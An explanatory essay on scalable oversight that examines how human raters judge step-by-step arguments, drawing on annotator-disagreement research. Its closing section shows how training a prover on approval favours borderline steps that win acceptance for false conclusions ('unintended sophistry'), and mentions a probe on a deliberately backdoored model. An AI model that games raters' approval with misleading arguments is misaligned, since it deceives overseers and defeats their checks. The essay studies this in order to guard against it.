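# Borderline inference steps and AI provers trained to persuade

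## Step-by-step arguments and the people who check them

Language models can give reasons for their answers, usually as a series of short steps in ordinary language. Researchers in *scalable oversight*, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system, have proposed having people check these arguments and rewarding the model in training when they accept them. The method depends on people being able to tell whether each step follows from what came before. People agree about many steps but disagree about some even after reading carefully, and a model rewarded for approval could learn to use those disputed steps to justify wrong answers.

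Suppose that an amateur theatre group asks an AI system about a theft. Someone took the projector from the group's hall over a weekend, and the committee wants to know whether the thief had a key. The system works from the committee's notes and argues that the answer is yes:

1. Priya was the last person to leave the hall on Friday night, and the rule is that the last person out locks the door. So locking the door was Priya's job that night.
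2. Locking the door was Priya's job, and on Saturday she told the caretaker that she had "seen to everything" before she left. So Priya locked the door.
3. Priya locked the door on her way out, and nobody touched it again until the thief came. So the door was locked when the thief came.
4. The door was locked when the thief came. The only ways into the locked hall are to use a key or to break something, and the thief broke nothing. So the thief had a key.

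The answer is wrong. When Priya said "everything", she meant the chairs and the washing-up. She forgot the door, and the thief walked in. Yet every fact the system took from the notes is true, including the fact about what she told the caretaker.

Most readers would accept steps 1, 3 and 4, but they could disagree about step 2 without misreading anything. A lenient reader would accept it because Priya knew that locking the door was her job, so when she said she had seen to everything, she was saying, among other things, that she had locked up. A stricter reader would object that people say this after clearing a room and may mean only the clearing, and that someone who has forgotten a task will still say it sincerely.

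Real readers divide in much the same way. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, asked native English speakers whether a statement was likely to be true given a short text, and had them write down why. One text said that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically palatable. The statement was that he has a very large pundit following because of that stance. One reader accepted it because "most pundits" could well amount to a very large following. Another pointed out that "most" might mean only two pundits out of three, and that they might follow him for other reasons. Overall, 40 percent of the answers were "true", 30 percent "could be either" and 30 percent "false".

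### Why train a model to write arguments

An argument is more useful than a bare yes or no when the person who must decide cannot work out the answer alone but may be able to follow someone else's reasoning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that many proposals for overseeing AI systems rest on the hypothesis that judging a solution is easier than producing one. In their set-up, a smaller model called the *verifier* stands in for a human checker and has to judge solutions that it could not have produced itself, however much data it had. They compare their aim to that of courts, which write opinions so that others can see whether a decision holds up.

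In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) have a person check a long derivation, or an audit of a long schedule, that the person could not have written. They caution that a model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, so the checker should not treat it as an account of that process. The checker can still assess whether the explanation, taken as an argument, supports the claim.

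The *prover* is the AI system that writes the argument and is rewarded when people accept it. A *step* is one move from one or more stated premises to one conclusion, and a *rater* is a person who judges whether a single step follows. In reinforcement learning, the usual method for this kind of training, the prover writes many arguments, each receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of argument more likely. If the score is the raters' approval, raters who accept step 2 give the argument about Priya full marks, just as they would a good argument for the right answer.

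Kirchner and colleagues avoided this by training on grade-school maths problems with known answers, so the reward could depend on correctness as well as on the verifier's acceptance. They describe this as the easier case. Oversight is necessary in the harder case, where nobody has the correct answers and the reward has to rely on approval instead.

### Arguments as trees

Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, gave multi-step arguments a standard form, the *entailment tree*. Its leaves are known facts, its inner nodes are intermediate conclusions, and its root is the claim that needs support. Premises *entail* a conclusion when it follows from them. In one step from their collection, "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" and the fact that light reflects off reflective objects together entail that light reflects off a mirror. The researchers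 collected 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions, with 3.2 steps on average, and told annotators to put a single inference in each step and to include all the knowledge a young child would need.

*Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (2022) has a compact notation for steps, with *l* for leaves, *e* for intermediate conclusions and *h* for the root. In that notation the argument about the hall is:

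- l₁ ∧ l₂ ⇒ e₁ (last to leave, and the rule; so the door was her job)
- e₁ ∧ l₃ ⇒ e₂ (her job, and what she told the caretaker; so she locked it)
- e₂ ∧ l₄ ⇒ e₃ (she locked it, and nobody touched it; so it was locked when the thief came)
- e₃ ∧ l₅ ∧ l₆ ⇒ h (locked, only two ways in, no damage; so the thief had a key)

A system can also build a tree from the top down. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that start from the claim, propose two or three premises that would together establish it, and then break down each premise in the same way until they reach something already known.

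The tree form separates whether the leaves are true from whether each step's conclusion follows from its premises, two questions that a reader of continuous prose tends to treat as one. If all the leaves are true and every conclusion follows, the root must be true. In the hall argument, all six leaves are true but the root is false, so at least one of the four steps must have failed, and raters can check them one at a time.

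The research organisation Ought (2020) tried this with arguments about film reviews. An expert who had read the whole review built a tree for a claim about it, sometimes a false one. Each participant then saw one step without the rest of the tree and estimated how likely the claim was, given the subclaims or quotations offered for it. The whole tree failed if participants thought any single step was likely to be invalid. One false claim was that the film features a group of high-school activists, and the quotations behind it described "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate. A participant who took "kids" literally was reading English normally, like the committee member who takes "everything" to include the door. But the participant would have understood the word correctly after reading the rest of the review,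 while nothing else in the committee's notes would help with Priya.

### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues say that for such checking to work, it needs two properties from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies how a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier.

- *Completeness*: on every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
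- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover wrote it, including provers that are trying to deceive it.

Let x be a problem, π(x) the prover's solution, v the verifier's score from 0 to 1, and c an indicator that equals 1 when the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Completeness requires c(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1 for every x. Soundness requires that for every x and every prover π′ from the same family of models, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0 then v(x, π′(x)) = 0. Soundness is restricted to one family because the verifier only has to withstand the kind of model that people actually ask for answers. Because c depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer by a bad step counts as correct.

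A verifier who accepts everything never rejects a correct solution but has no soundness, while one who rejects everything is sound but never accepts a correct solution. Raters who accept step 2 commit a *false approval*, which means accepting an argument whose conclusion is wrong. Raters who reject step 2 stop this argument, but they would also reject the same step if Priya had remembered the door that Friday, and the answer they turned away would then be correct.

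Kirchner and colleagues concede that in informal domains neither people nor models can be perfect on either count. They settle for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions but few of the wrong ones that an adversary finds with limited optimisation. The limit matters because a prover trained for a long time on raters' approval may search much harder than the adversaries in such a test.

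*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) objects that the definition builds correctness into checkability, which it calls unnatural because a model may well be wrong about some problems while giving correct and checkable proofs for others. It proposes instead to fix one model as the solver and train a separate prover to rewrite the solver's work in checkable form while keeping the solver's answer.

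Zhang and colleagues keep both properties but allow for human mistakes. In their protocol, a person asks the model for details and checks them one at a time. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed. A true claim is accepted with a probability of at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. If that chance is 95 percent in each round, the guaranteed probability of acceptance is about 81 percent with four rounds and 60 percent with ten.

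Their guarantee against false claims also requires a known limit on how often a check can pass when the claim is false. Some tasks have such a limit. For example, if a conference schedule has to meet J requirements and the organiser checks one of them at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. Nobody has such a number for step 2. Zhang and colleagues also treat a wrong verdict as an error in carrying out a check, and they restrict the model to statements with definite truth values. "Priya locked the door" has a definite truth value, but "It follows from what she said that she locked the door" has one only after somebody has specified what "follows" means.

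### Two standards of "follows"

In formal logic, premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every possible case where the premises are true. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) contrasts this strict standard with the looser one used in most research on language technology, which goes back to Dagan, Glickman and Magnini's opening paper in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). Dagan et al. define a text as entailing a statement if people would typically infer the statement from the text, given an ordinary command of the language and ordinary background knowledge. Very probable inferences count even when they are not certain. For example, one of their texts reports a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. They mark "the cardinal died in 1993" as entailed, though they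 grant that he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994. Step 2 fails the strict standard because its premises are true of what really happened at the hall, but its conclusion is false. Whether it meets the looser standard depends on how a typical reader would understand "seen to everything", and readers disagree about that.

Under the looser standard, people can also largely agree on an inference that fails the strict one. In one item from *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), 82 of 100 annotators judged that technological advancement entails advancement in electronics, although plenty of technology is not electronic.

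Researchers argued early on about whether to tighten the definition. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, one side wanted precise rules about how much world knowledge a reader may bring in, and the other wanted a task that untrained people would find natural. The field has mostly taken the second approach. Dalvi and colleagues adopted the looser standard for their trees, where a step is valid if it is one that "a person would typically infer". The drawback, according to Weir and colleagues, is that without careful instruction, annotators struggle to decide where to set the threshold between strict deduction and fallible common sense, and they set it in different places.

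Mathematicians can avoid the problem by writing proofs for a machine to check. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and their proofs. According to *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), a Lean proof is either accepted by the kernel, the core program that checks it, or fails with an error. This works because the symbols and the rules for combining them have fixed meanings before anyone writes the proof. Ordinary words lack such fixed meanings, so a program can't look up whether a step that depends on them is valid. For example, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters split over whether someone who swats a thing must be doing it forcefully.

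Translating the argument into a formal language does not remove the difficulty either. Zhang and colleagues mention a system that turns informal proofs into formal goals for a proof assistant to check, and they note that the formal theorem may not match the author's original claim. To check step 2 in Lean, someone would first have to decide how to formalize what Priya said, including what "everything" covers. Lean would accept the step with an added premise that if Priya says she has seen to everything, then she has locked the door, and would reject it without that premise.

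## What a borderline step is, and how often raters disagree

A rater who reads step 2 of the hall argument must either grant or refuse the unstated premise that "everything" covers the door, as must someone who formalizes the step for Lean. A step's *acceptance rate* is the share of a rater population that would accept it after careful reading. If 100 people read step 2 carefully and 70 accept it, its acceptance rate is about 70 percent. A step is *borderline* if careful raters split on it, so that its acceptance rate is far from both 0 and 100 percent. Any exact cut-off is a convention. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* counted 100 annotators as converging when at least 80 gave the same answer. By that convention, a step is borderline when its acceptance rate is between 20 and 80 percent.

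The acceptance rate measures people's judgments of a step, so we need a separate measure of how well the step tracks the truth. The *reliability* of a step is how often its conclusion is true in the situations where its premises are true. For step 2, these are the evenings when the person whose job is to lock up tells the caretaker that she has "seen to everything". If she has locked the door on half of those evenings, the reliability of step 2 is 50 percent.

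A step is *exploitable* if its acceptance rate is higher than its reliability. This is only a working definition, but there is a reason for comparing these two numbers. Let *a* be the acceptance rate and *r* the reliability. Raters see only the words of the step, so they accept it equally often whether or not the door was locked. A rater picked at random then

- accepts the step although its conclusion is false with probability a(1 − r), and
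- rejects the step although its conclusion is true with probability r(1 − a).

The rate of accepting false conclusions minus the rate of rejecting true ones is a(1 − r) − r(1 − a) = a − r. So on an exploitable step, raters make more mistakes in the prover's favour than against it. With a = 0.7 and r = 0.5, they accept a false conclusion in 35 percent of cases and reject a true one in 15 percent.

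Borderline steps need not be exploitable. Suppose people have locked up on 90 percent of the evenings when they say such things. Raters who accept step 2 only 70 percent of the time are then too strict on balance, although they still accept a false conclusion 7 percent of the time. A step can also be exploitable without being borderline, if it often fails but nearly everyone accepts it.

The definition doesn't specify which situations to count. The premises of step 2 fit both volunteers who say they have seen to everything while holding the keys and volunteers who say it while holding a mop, but those with the keys are probably more likely to have locked up. A reliability figure therefore means little until someone specifies which cases it covers.

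### Careless readings, hard steps and false premises

Raters also disagree about steps that are not borderline. A rater may skim step 4, miss the statement that the thief broke nothing, and reject a sound inference. She would change her verdict on a second reading. The acceptance rate counts only careful judgments, so her mistake does not affect it.

*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes VariErr, a dataset meant to separate such slips from real differences of opinion. Annotators labelled pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 labels with explanations. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. An annotator who no longer accepts her own explanation probably made a mistake. If the explanation still seems plausible, the label more likely reflects a real difference in interpretation.

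Some steps have a clear answer, but raters disagree on them because they are hard. For *X-PARADE* (2023), annotators with experience as translators compared Wikipedia paragraphs on the same subject in two languages and marked which parts of one a reader could infer from the other. In one pair, the English paragraph said that European brown hares change their behaviour in spring. The Spanish paragraph said that hares fight only in the mating season, and later said that this season is spring. The English statement follows from the two Spanish ones, but only some annotators connected them.

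The researchers re-examined 41 disputed passages from Spanish and English pairs. They judged that 29 did follow and that only three depended on how much background knowledge the reader has. Spelling out the inference would presumably end most of these disputes, but not the one about Priya, because both sides already see how step 2 is meant to work. The researchers accepted quite indirect inferences, however, and a stricter group might have left more than three cases open.

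A false premise is another kind of problem, because it concerns the leaves of the tree rather than the steps. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, separated the two by having raters assume that all stated facts were right when they judged a step's logic. One of their examples gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the step counts as correct because the conclusion follows from the numbers given. In a separate task, raters checked the facts against Wikipedia. Someone can find the error by looking up the population of Texas, without judging whether any step follows.

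### Whether a disputed step hides an error

If competent readers still disagree about step 2 after reading it carefully, perhaps neither side is wrong. In that case, the step contains no error for a prover to hide.

But the committee asked whether the thief had a key, not whether step 2 is a fair reading of Priya's words, and the thief did not have one. Whether the final conclusion is true does not depend on how raters feel about the steps, so it can still be used to separate good steps from bad ones. Reliability measures whether a way of arguing tends to lead to true conclusions. If arguments that rely on remarks like Priya's keep ending in false answers, then relying on such remarks is a bad way to argue, even if no rule of language forbids it.

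The objection has more force when the conclusion is vague. In an item from *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, a speaker complains that a venue is too small and adds that about 40,000 people once squeezed into it. Three of the five original annotators thought it followed that the venue doesn't hold many people, and the other two thought the text contradicted this. The annotators disagree about how many people count as "many", so more facts about the venue would not settle the question. Until someone defines "many", the step has no reliability to measure. The step can still do harm if the argument uses the vague conclusion to infer something definite and false, such as that the venue could not take a crowd of 30,000.

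The same work distinguishes uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about how to interpret a sentence. In another of its items, someone calls something absurd and Sir James nods. Of 100 raters, 63 accepted that Sir James thinks it is absurd, 35 said that the text leaves this open and two said that the text contradicts it. The raters may all understand the words the same way and disagree only about how much a nod proves. Step 2 involves both kinds of uncertainty, because Priya may not have meant to include the door when she said "everything", and if she did, she may have been mistaken.

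### Splits that remain with more ratings and more context

Until about 2019, most researchers who collected such judgments treated disagreement as noise around one right answer and took a majority vote or an average. To test that assumption, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew 500 sentence pairs from five existing collections and showed each pair to 50 people, who used a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. They removed raters whose answers hardly correlated with anyone else's or who had too few usable answers, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

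Some raters push every slider further to the right than others do. To correct for this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski rescaled each rater's scores within each batch of 20 pairs to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, if one rater gives three pairs the scores 10, 20 and 30, and another gives them 30, 40 and 50, their rescaled scores are identical. General leniency therefore cannot explain the disagreements that remain. These are specific to the item, so a rater who is lenient about one pair may be strict about the next. The correction would not remove leniency confined to one sort of inference, such as guesses about what people intend.

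If the remaining disagreement were noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve around the right answer. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then compared how well the models predicted the ten ratings. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20 percent the fit had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the total weight. The extra clusters generally improved the predictions, so they were not due to which people happened to be asked. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether a person who "confesses that" something happened must be telling the truth.

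More context can settle some ambiguities, as the rest of the review would have settled what "kids" meant in Ought's film example, but raters disagreed more when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed them more text. The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related word to get a second sentence. Some raters saw only the two words, others saw the two sentences, and others saw the second sentence together with the whole paragraph around the first. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs.

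In one example, raters who saw single words mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". When given a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, raters were divided, with more deciding that the text ruled out picnicking than thinking it was still possible. The researchers suggest that people share default meanings for isolated words but guess differently at the writer's intentions when they read a paragraph.

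They also warn that long texts tire raters, who then give scattered answers even when they do not really disagree. Such scatter should not form clusters, so they measured how much the extra clusters helped to predict unseen ratings. That figure rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but was about the same for paragraphs, at 0.22. Tiredness may therefore account for some of the rise in variance from sentences to paragraphs. Still, these results show no sign that context reduces disagreement.

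In a newer experiment, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) used 225 image captions, each paired with a statement that earlier annotators thought the caption neither confirmed nor ruled out. Five people judged each statement against the caption and later against the photograph, which usually shows much that a caption omits. All five agreed on 105 statements when judging from the caption and on 92 when judging from the photograph. With the photograph, disagreement fell for 63 statements and rose for 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero.

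Riedler and colleagues also asked the raters how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 6. Confidence averaged 5.39 when all five agreed on a caption and 4.67 when they split 3–2. People on both sides of a split tend to be fairly sure of their answers, so asking raters to flag steps they're unsure about would miss many borderline steps.

### A hundred raters for each item

Five people are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. SNLI and MNLI are two widely used collections of sentence pairs, and each pair in their development sets, which researchers use to check models they are still working on, already had five labels. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new judgments on each of 3,113 of these pairs to create a dataset called ChaosNLI. Raters chose whether the statement was definitely correct given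 the text, definitely incorrect, or neither.

One text describes a woman in a tan top, jeans and headphones sitting on a bench. The statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators passed this inference and two refused it. Of the 100 new raters, seven passed it and 93 chose "neither".

A second text describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. The original raters again voted 3–2 in favour, but the new raters split 50–50.

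The same vote of 3–2 thus came from acceptance rates of 7 percent and 50 percent. If each of five raters independently accepts a step with probability *a*, the probability that at least three accept it is

10a³(1 − a)² + 5a⁴(1 − a) + a⁵.

For a = 0.5 this is one half. For a = 0.07 it is about 0.003, so a result like the original vote on the headphones would be rare for any given item. But the item came from SNLI's development set, which has about 10,000 pairs, so a few such accidents are likely. The original annotators may also have worked under somewhat different instructions. The new majority differed from the old one for 25 percent of the SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MNLI pairs. This is a problem for any rule that passes or fails a step on the vote of a small panel.

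Carelessness does not explain these splits. To qualify, raters had to label five easy pairs correctly, on which an earlier group had almost all agreed. About one in ten later pairs was another such check, and raters whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75 percent lost access to the task. Nie and colleagues also had new raters give another 100 labels to each of 200 randomly chosen pairs from each collection. The new group divided in nearly the same proportions as the old one. The average distance between the two groups' votes, on a measure that equals 0 when the proportions are identical, was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. A guess that raters would always divide equally among the three answers was off by 0.38 and 0.30.

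ChaosNLI cannot show how common borderline steps are in ordinary text. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. In a pilot they collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five had agreed. The labels on these pairs had an average entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. (Entropy is a measure of spread that equals 0 when everyone gives the same answer.)

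A third part of ChaosNLI uses a whole development set of 1,532 short stories rather than selected items. Raters chose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end. On most stories, they either largely agreed or divided almost evenly. In one story, Uncle Jock becomes rich, lives well for a year and is poor again. 48 raters chose the explanation that he went to town and bought extravagant things, and 52 chose the explanation that he managed his money poorly. However, these raters had to choose between two explanations and did not judge whether a single step follows.

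The votes also don't measure how reliable the inference is. Nobody knows how often a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on is listening to music, but the figure is probably well above 7 percent. If so, this step is the opposite of exploitable, because raters who had to say whether the statement was "definitely correct" rejected an inference that usually leads to a true conclusion. Many of them might have accepted it if they had been asked whether the statement was likely. A step's acceptance rate therefore depends on the question and on who answers it, and changing the instructions can change the rate considerably.

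### Where the disagreement comes from

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* sorted several hundred pairs, most of them from ChaosNLI, by what might make raters disagree. Its ten categories fall into three groups: the meaning of the sentences is uncertain, the instructions leave something open, or raters follow habits of their own. Some pairs had more than one cause. The most common, in 29 percent of the pairs in the main sample, was an inference that is likely but not certain, like the one from Sir James's nod. Word meanings were a cause in 17 percent. In 12 percent it was unclear whether two expressions referred to the same person or thing, and in 12 percent the conclusion added a small detail that was not in the premises.

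The votes in the table come from ChaosNLI, which has 100 for each item.

| What the text gives | Conclusion | Accept / leave open / contradict | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahangir's wife built something for her father, who was Prime Minister | Her husband was Prime Minister | 24 / 45 / 31 | Whether it is the same office-holder |
| White townsfolk make something sound convincing | They think it sounds convincing | 68 / 27 / 5 | Similar wording |
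| 58 percent of a company's hospital beds are empty | 58 percent of the beds are empty, said the report | 97 / 3 / 0 | Small addition |
| "Current history" adds a major point | Current American history adds a major point | 32 / 67 / 1 | Small addition |
| Windsurfing equipment is for hire in Tel Aviv | It is for hire there all year round | 7 / 93 / 0 | Small addition |

All three additions go beyond the text, but their acceptance rates range from 7 to 97 percent. Raters seem to overlook an addition more easily when it is far from the main point of the sentence. The text about the hospital beds never mentions a report, yet nearly all raters accepted that addition. Few people would dispute a prover's step that added an unsupported detail of this kind. Such a step is not borderline, but a prover could exploit it if the details were often false.

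Raters sometimes mostly agree even when an item has a possible cause of disagreement. At least 80 of the 100 raters gave the same answer on a quarter of the items with small additions and on 13 percent of the items with a likely but uncertain inference.

Wording appears to be a weak guide to which steps are borderline. Words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only" might be expected to cause disagreement, because they change which inferences a sentence supports and people easily lose track of them. "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "No dogs bark" does not imply that no animals bark. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tagged the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI for such words and compared the tags with the votes. Conclusions that contained them attracted somewhat more disagreement, but the difference was sensitive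 to errors in the tagging. These features explained only a few percent of the variation between pairs and could not identify the most disputed ones. In one pair, the text states that tourist offices can be very helpful, and the conclusion is that some tourist offices are very unhelpful. The conclusion contains none of the words that the tagger treats as triggers, yet 25 raters accepted it, 49 left it open and 26 saw a contradiction. Because the pairs all come from the disputed end of SNLI and MNLI, wording might explain more in an ordinary sample.

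Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that disagreement between raters should count as a real difference in interpretation mainly when it comes from ambiguity in the text. Clearer instructions can remove disagreement caused by vague ones. When raters accept a conclusion because it repeats the premise's words, Jayaweera and Dorr think this is more likely an error. But they concede that no established method separates these three causes, so a split vote alone does not show which one produced it.

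### Reasoning written by language models

The experiments so far used pairs of sentences that people wrote or that researchers produced by swapping words. For their REVEAL dataset, Jacovi and colleagues instead collected step-by-step answers from three language models to questions about general knowledge, sport and rough numerical estimates. Thirteen annotators went through three rounds of piloting and training, and five of them rated nearly every step. For a step that draws an inference, annotators were asked whether the inference was "consistent with the previous steps", and they could answer "correct inference" or "incorrect inference". An inference can be consistent with the previous steps without following from them, and some annotators may have taken the question literally.

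Agreement on the logical steps was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. The formula is

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected.

D_observed is how often two raters of the same step disagree. D_expected is how often two verdicts on the same step would disagree if all the verdicts were shuffled at random among the steps. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

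The correction matters a great deal when most steps are fine. Suppose raters accept 85 percent of all steps, roughly the share of logical steps that REVEAL's raters found correct. Two verdicts drawn at random then differ 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5 percent of the time. An alpha of 0.46 means that two raters of the same step disagree 1 − 0.46 = 54 percent as often as that, or about 14 percent of the time. They agree about 86 percent of the time, but much of that agreement comes from the many steps that almost anybody would accept.

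Jacovi and colleagues set aside the 18 percent of answers that had at least one step on which fewer than three raters gave the same label. Disputes about whether a source supports a stated fact were far more common than disputes about logic, with 199 factual steps and 52 logical ones listed in the analysis. Five votes between two options always include at least three that match, so a 3–2 split on whether an inference is correct counts as agreement. The 52 logical steps presumably made the list because some raters gave no verdict on the logic, for instance because they took the step for a statement of fact. The 18 percent could therefore be higher or lower than the share of answers that contain a borderline step.

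The researchers read the disputed steps to find out what had gone wrong, and could assign several causes to each. Among the logical steps, 42 percent involved a calculation or unit conversion that had a clear answer but was difficult to check. In 31 percent, a reference or standard of comparison was unclear, as when an answer mentions *Westworld* without specifying the film or the television series. In 29 percent, the step followed a faulty one, and in 23 percent the raters disagreed about whether the step was relevant.

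World knowledge was a factor in 15 percent of the disputed logical steps and 26 percent of the disputed factual ones. Some raters assumed that an animal with prey is a predator, or that a civil war takes place within one country, while others refused to add anything the text did not state. The disagreement about Priya also depends on how much a reader may add from ordinary experience. Jacovi and colleagues think better guidance on using world knowledge would reduce such disputes. Weir and colleagues later wrote RDTE, a detailed set of criteria for scoring steps, with a similar aim.

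Agreement is lower still when raters have to find the inferences themselves. In *X-PARADE*, depending on the languages, alpha was 0.53 to 0.66 for whether a sentence contained new information, but only 0.16 to 0.25 for whether it contained something a reader could infer. Much of that gap probably comes from some annotators missing inferences, as in the hares example.

Newer studies of model reasoning report widely varying levels of agreement, partly because they ask for different judgments and measure agreement differently. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) had three experts annotate the reasoning of AI systems doing research. On an adjusted measure, their agreement reached 0.98 for the steps in the reasoning but ranged from 0.74 to 0.91 for how the steps were connected. If each judgment was a yes or a no, 0.74 means that two experts agreed on about 87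 percent of the connections. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), experts scored how well models reasoned about the outcomes of experiments, and two experts' scores for the same reasoning correlated at only 0.65.

Raters agree more often when the task has tight rules. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three people used written definitions of each type of error to check the steps models took to solve logic puzzles. Any two raters agreed on 89 to 93 percent of their judgments, though these percentages include agreement by chance. The raters also had to mark an error whenever they were unsure, which settles many doubtful cases in advance. In *MiraMind* (2025), on reasoning about mental health, agreement ranged from 0.83 to 0.92, and more borderline cases arose over whether a step was necessary than over the other qualities raters judged.

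Researchers often remove the most disputed steps before using such data to test an automatic checker. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning about sound recordings, first had two language models label every step. Two people reviewed a sample of the cases where the models agreed, and they agreed on the position of more than 95 percent of the errors. *AudioProcessBench* used human annotators where the models disagreed, and discarded any piece of reasoning on which three annotators gave three different answers. Jacovi and colleagues likewise tested automatic checkers only on the answers without a low-agreement step.

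A checker can therefore score well on a benchmark that contains few steps like step 2. Nie and colleagues did test models on disputed items, sorting the ChaosNLI pairs by how much the raters agreed. Models from 2020 matched the majority label on about 90 percent of the pairs with the most agreement, but on only about 50 percent of those with the least. Today's models are much stronger, but when 100 raters split almost evenly, the majority label is close to random, so a better model cannot predict it much more reliably.

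## Why training for approval would favour weak borderline steps

A prover trained for approval will still make mistakes. There is a simple argument that the mistakes left after training will mostly be in borderline steps. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An argument from true premises to a false conclusion contains at least one bad step.
2. Raters accept bad borderline steps more often than plain errors, which are steps that nearly every careful rater rejects.
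3. Training reinforces whatever raters approve.
4. The prover's arguments vary enough that some of them contain bad borderline steps.
5. So the errors that survive training gather in borderline steps.

A *bad step* here is one with true premises and a false conclusion, like the step from Priya's remark to the locked door.

### A worked example

Suppose a prover writes 1,000 arguments from true premises to false conclusions. Of these, 900 contain a plain error, and raters approve 5 percent of them. The other 100 contain no plain error but rest on a bad borderline step, and raters approve 60 percent of them. A second group of raters then independently checks the arguments the first group approved.

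| | Plain error | Bad borderline step | Share that is borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the prover | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Approved once | 45 | 60 | 57% |
| Approved twice | about 2 | 36 | 94% |

Each round of approval multiplies the ratio of borderline to plain errors by 0.60/0.05 = 12. The ratio starts at 1 to 9, so after *n* rounds it is 12ⁿ to 9. If only 1 percent of the arguments had a bad borderline step at the start, their share would be 59 percent after two rounds and 95 percent after three. Making such steps ten times rarer at the start therefore delays their rise by only about one round.

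Used only as a filter, approval stops all but 38 of the 1,000 wrong arguments, including most of the borderline ones. But a prover in training then writes new arguments that resemble the approved ones. If each round changed the mix of arguments in proportion to their approval, 57 percent of the wrong arguments would rest on a borderline step after one round, and 94 percent after two. Raters would approve 10.5 percent of the wrong arguments at first, 36 percent after one round and 57 percent after two. Real training algorithms do not adjust the mix in exactly this way, but they push it in the same direction.

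The example leaves out arguments for true conclusions. If the prover can also write a correct argument that 90 percent of raters accept, training will favour it over a wrong argument that 60 percent accept. The danger is therefore greatest on questions where the prover rarely finds the right answer, or where raters find even the best argument for it hard to accept.

### Selection without intent

The prover in the example doesn't need to know that its conclusion is false or that raters will disagree about a step. A model might write several drafts about the projector, some with an obvious gap and some that rely on Priya's remark. Raters approve the drafts with the remark more often, so training makes such drafts more common.

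*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of result *unintended sophistry*. The developers use ordinary training and want correct answers, but the model gets better at convincing people of wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with *intended sophistry*, where researchers deliberately prompt or train a model to mislead. "Unintended" describes only what the developers wanted, not what happens inside the model.

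In one experiment, they tested a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did no better than chance on models whose sophistry came from ordinary training. We would expect this if selection had produced the misleading arguments and the model had no internal signal of deception. But a probe can also fail because it doesn't transfer from one kind of model to another, so the result is weak evidence about intent.

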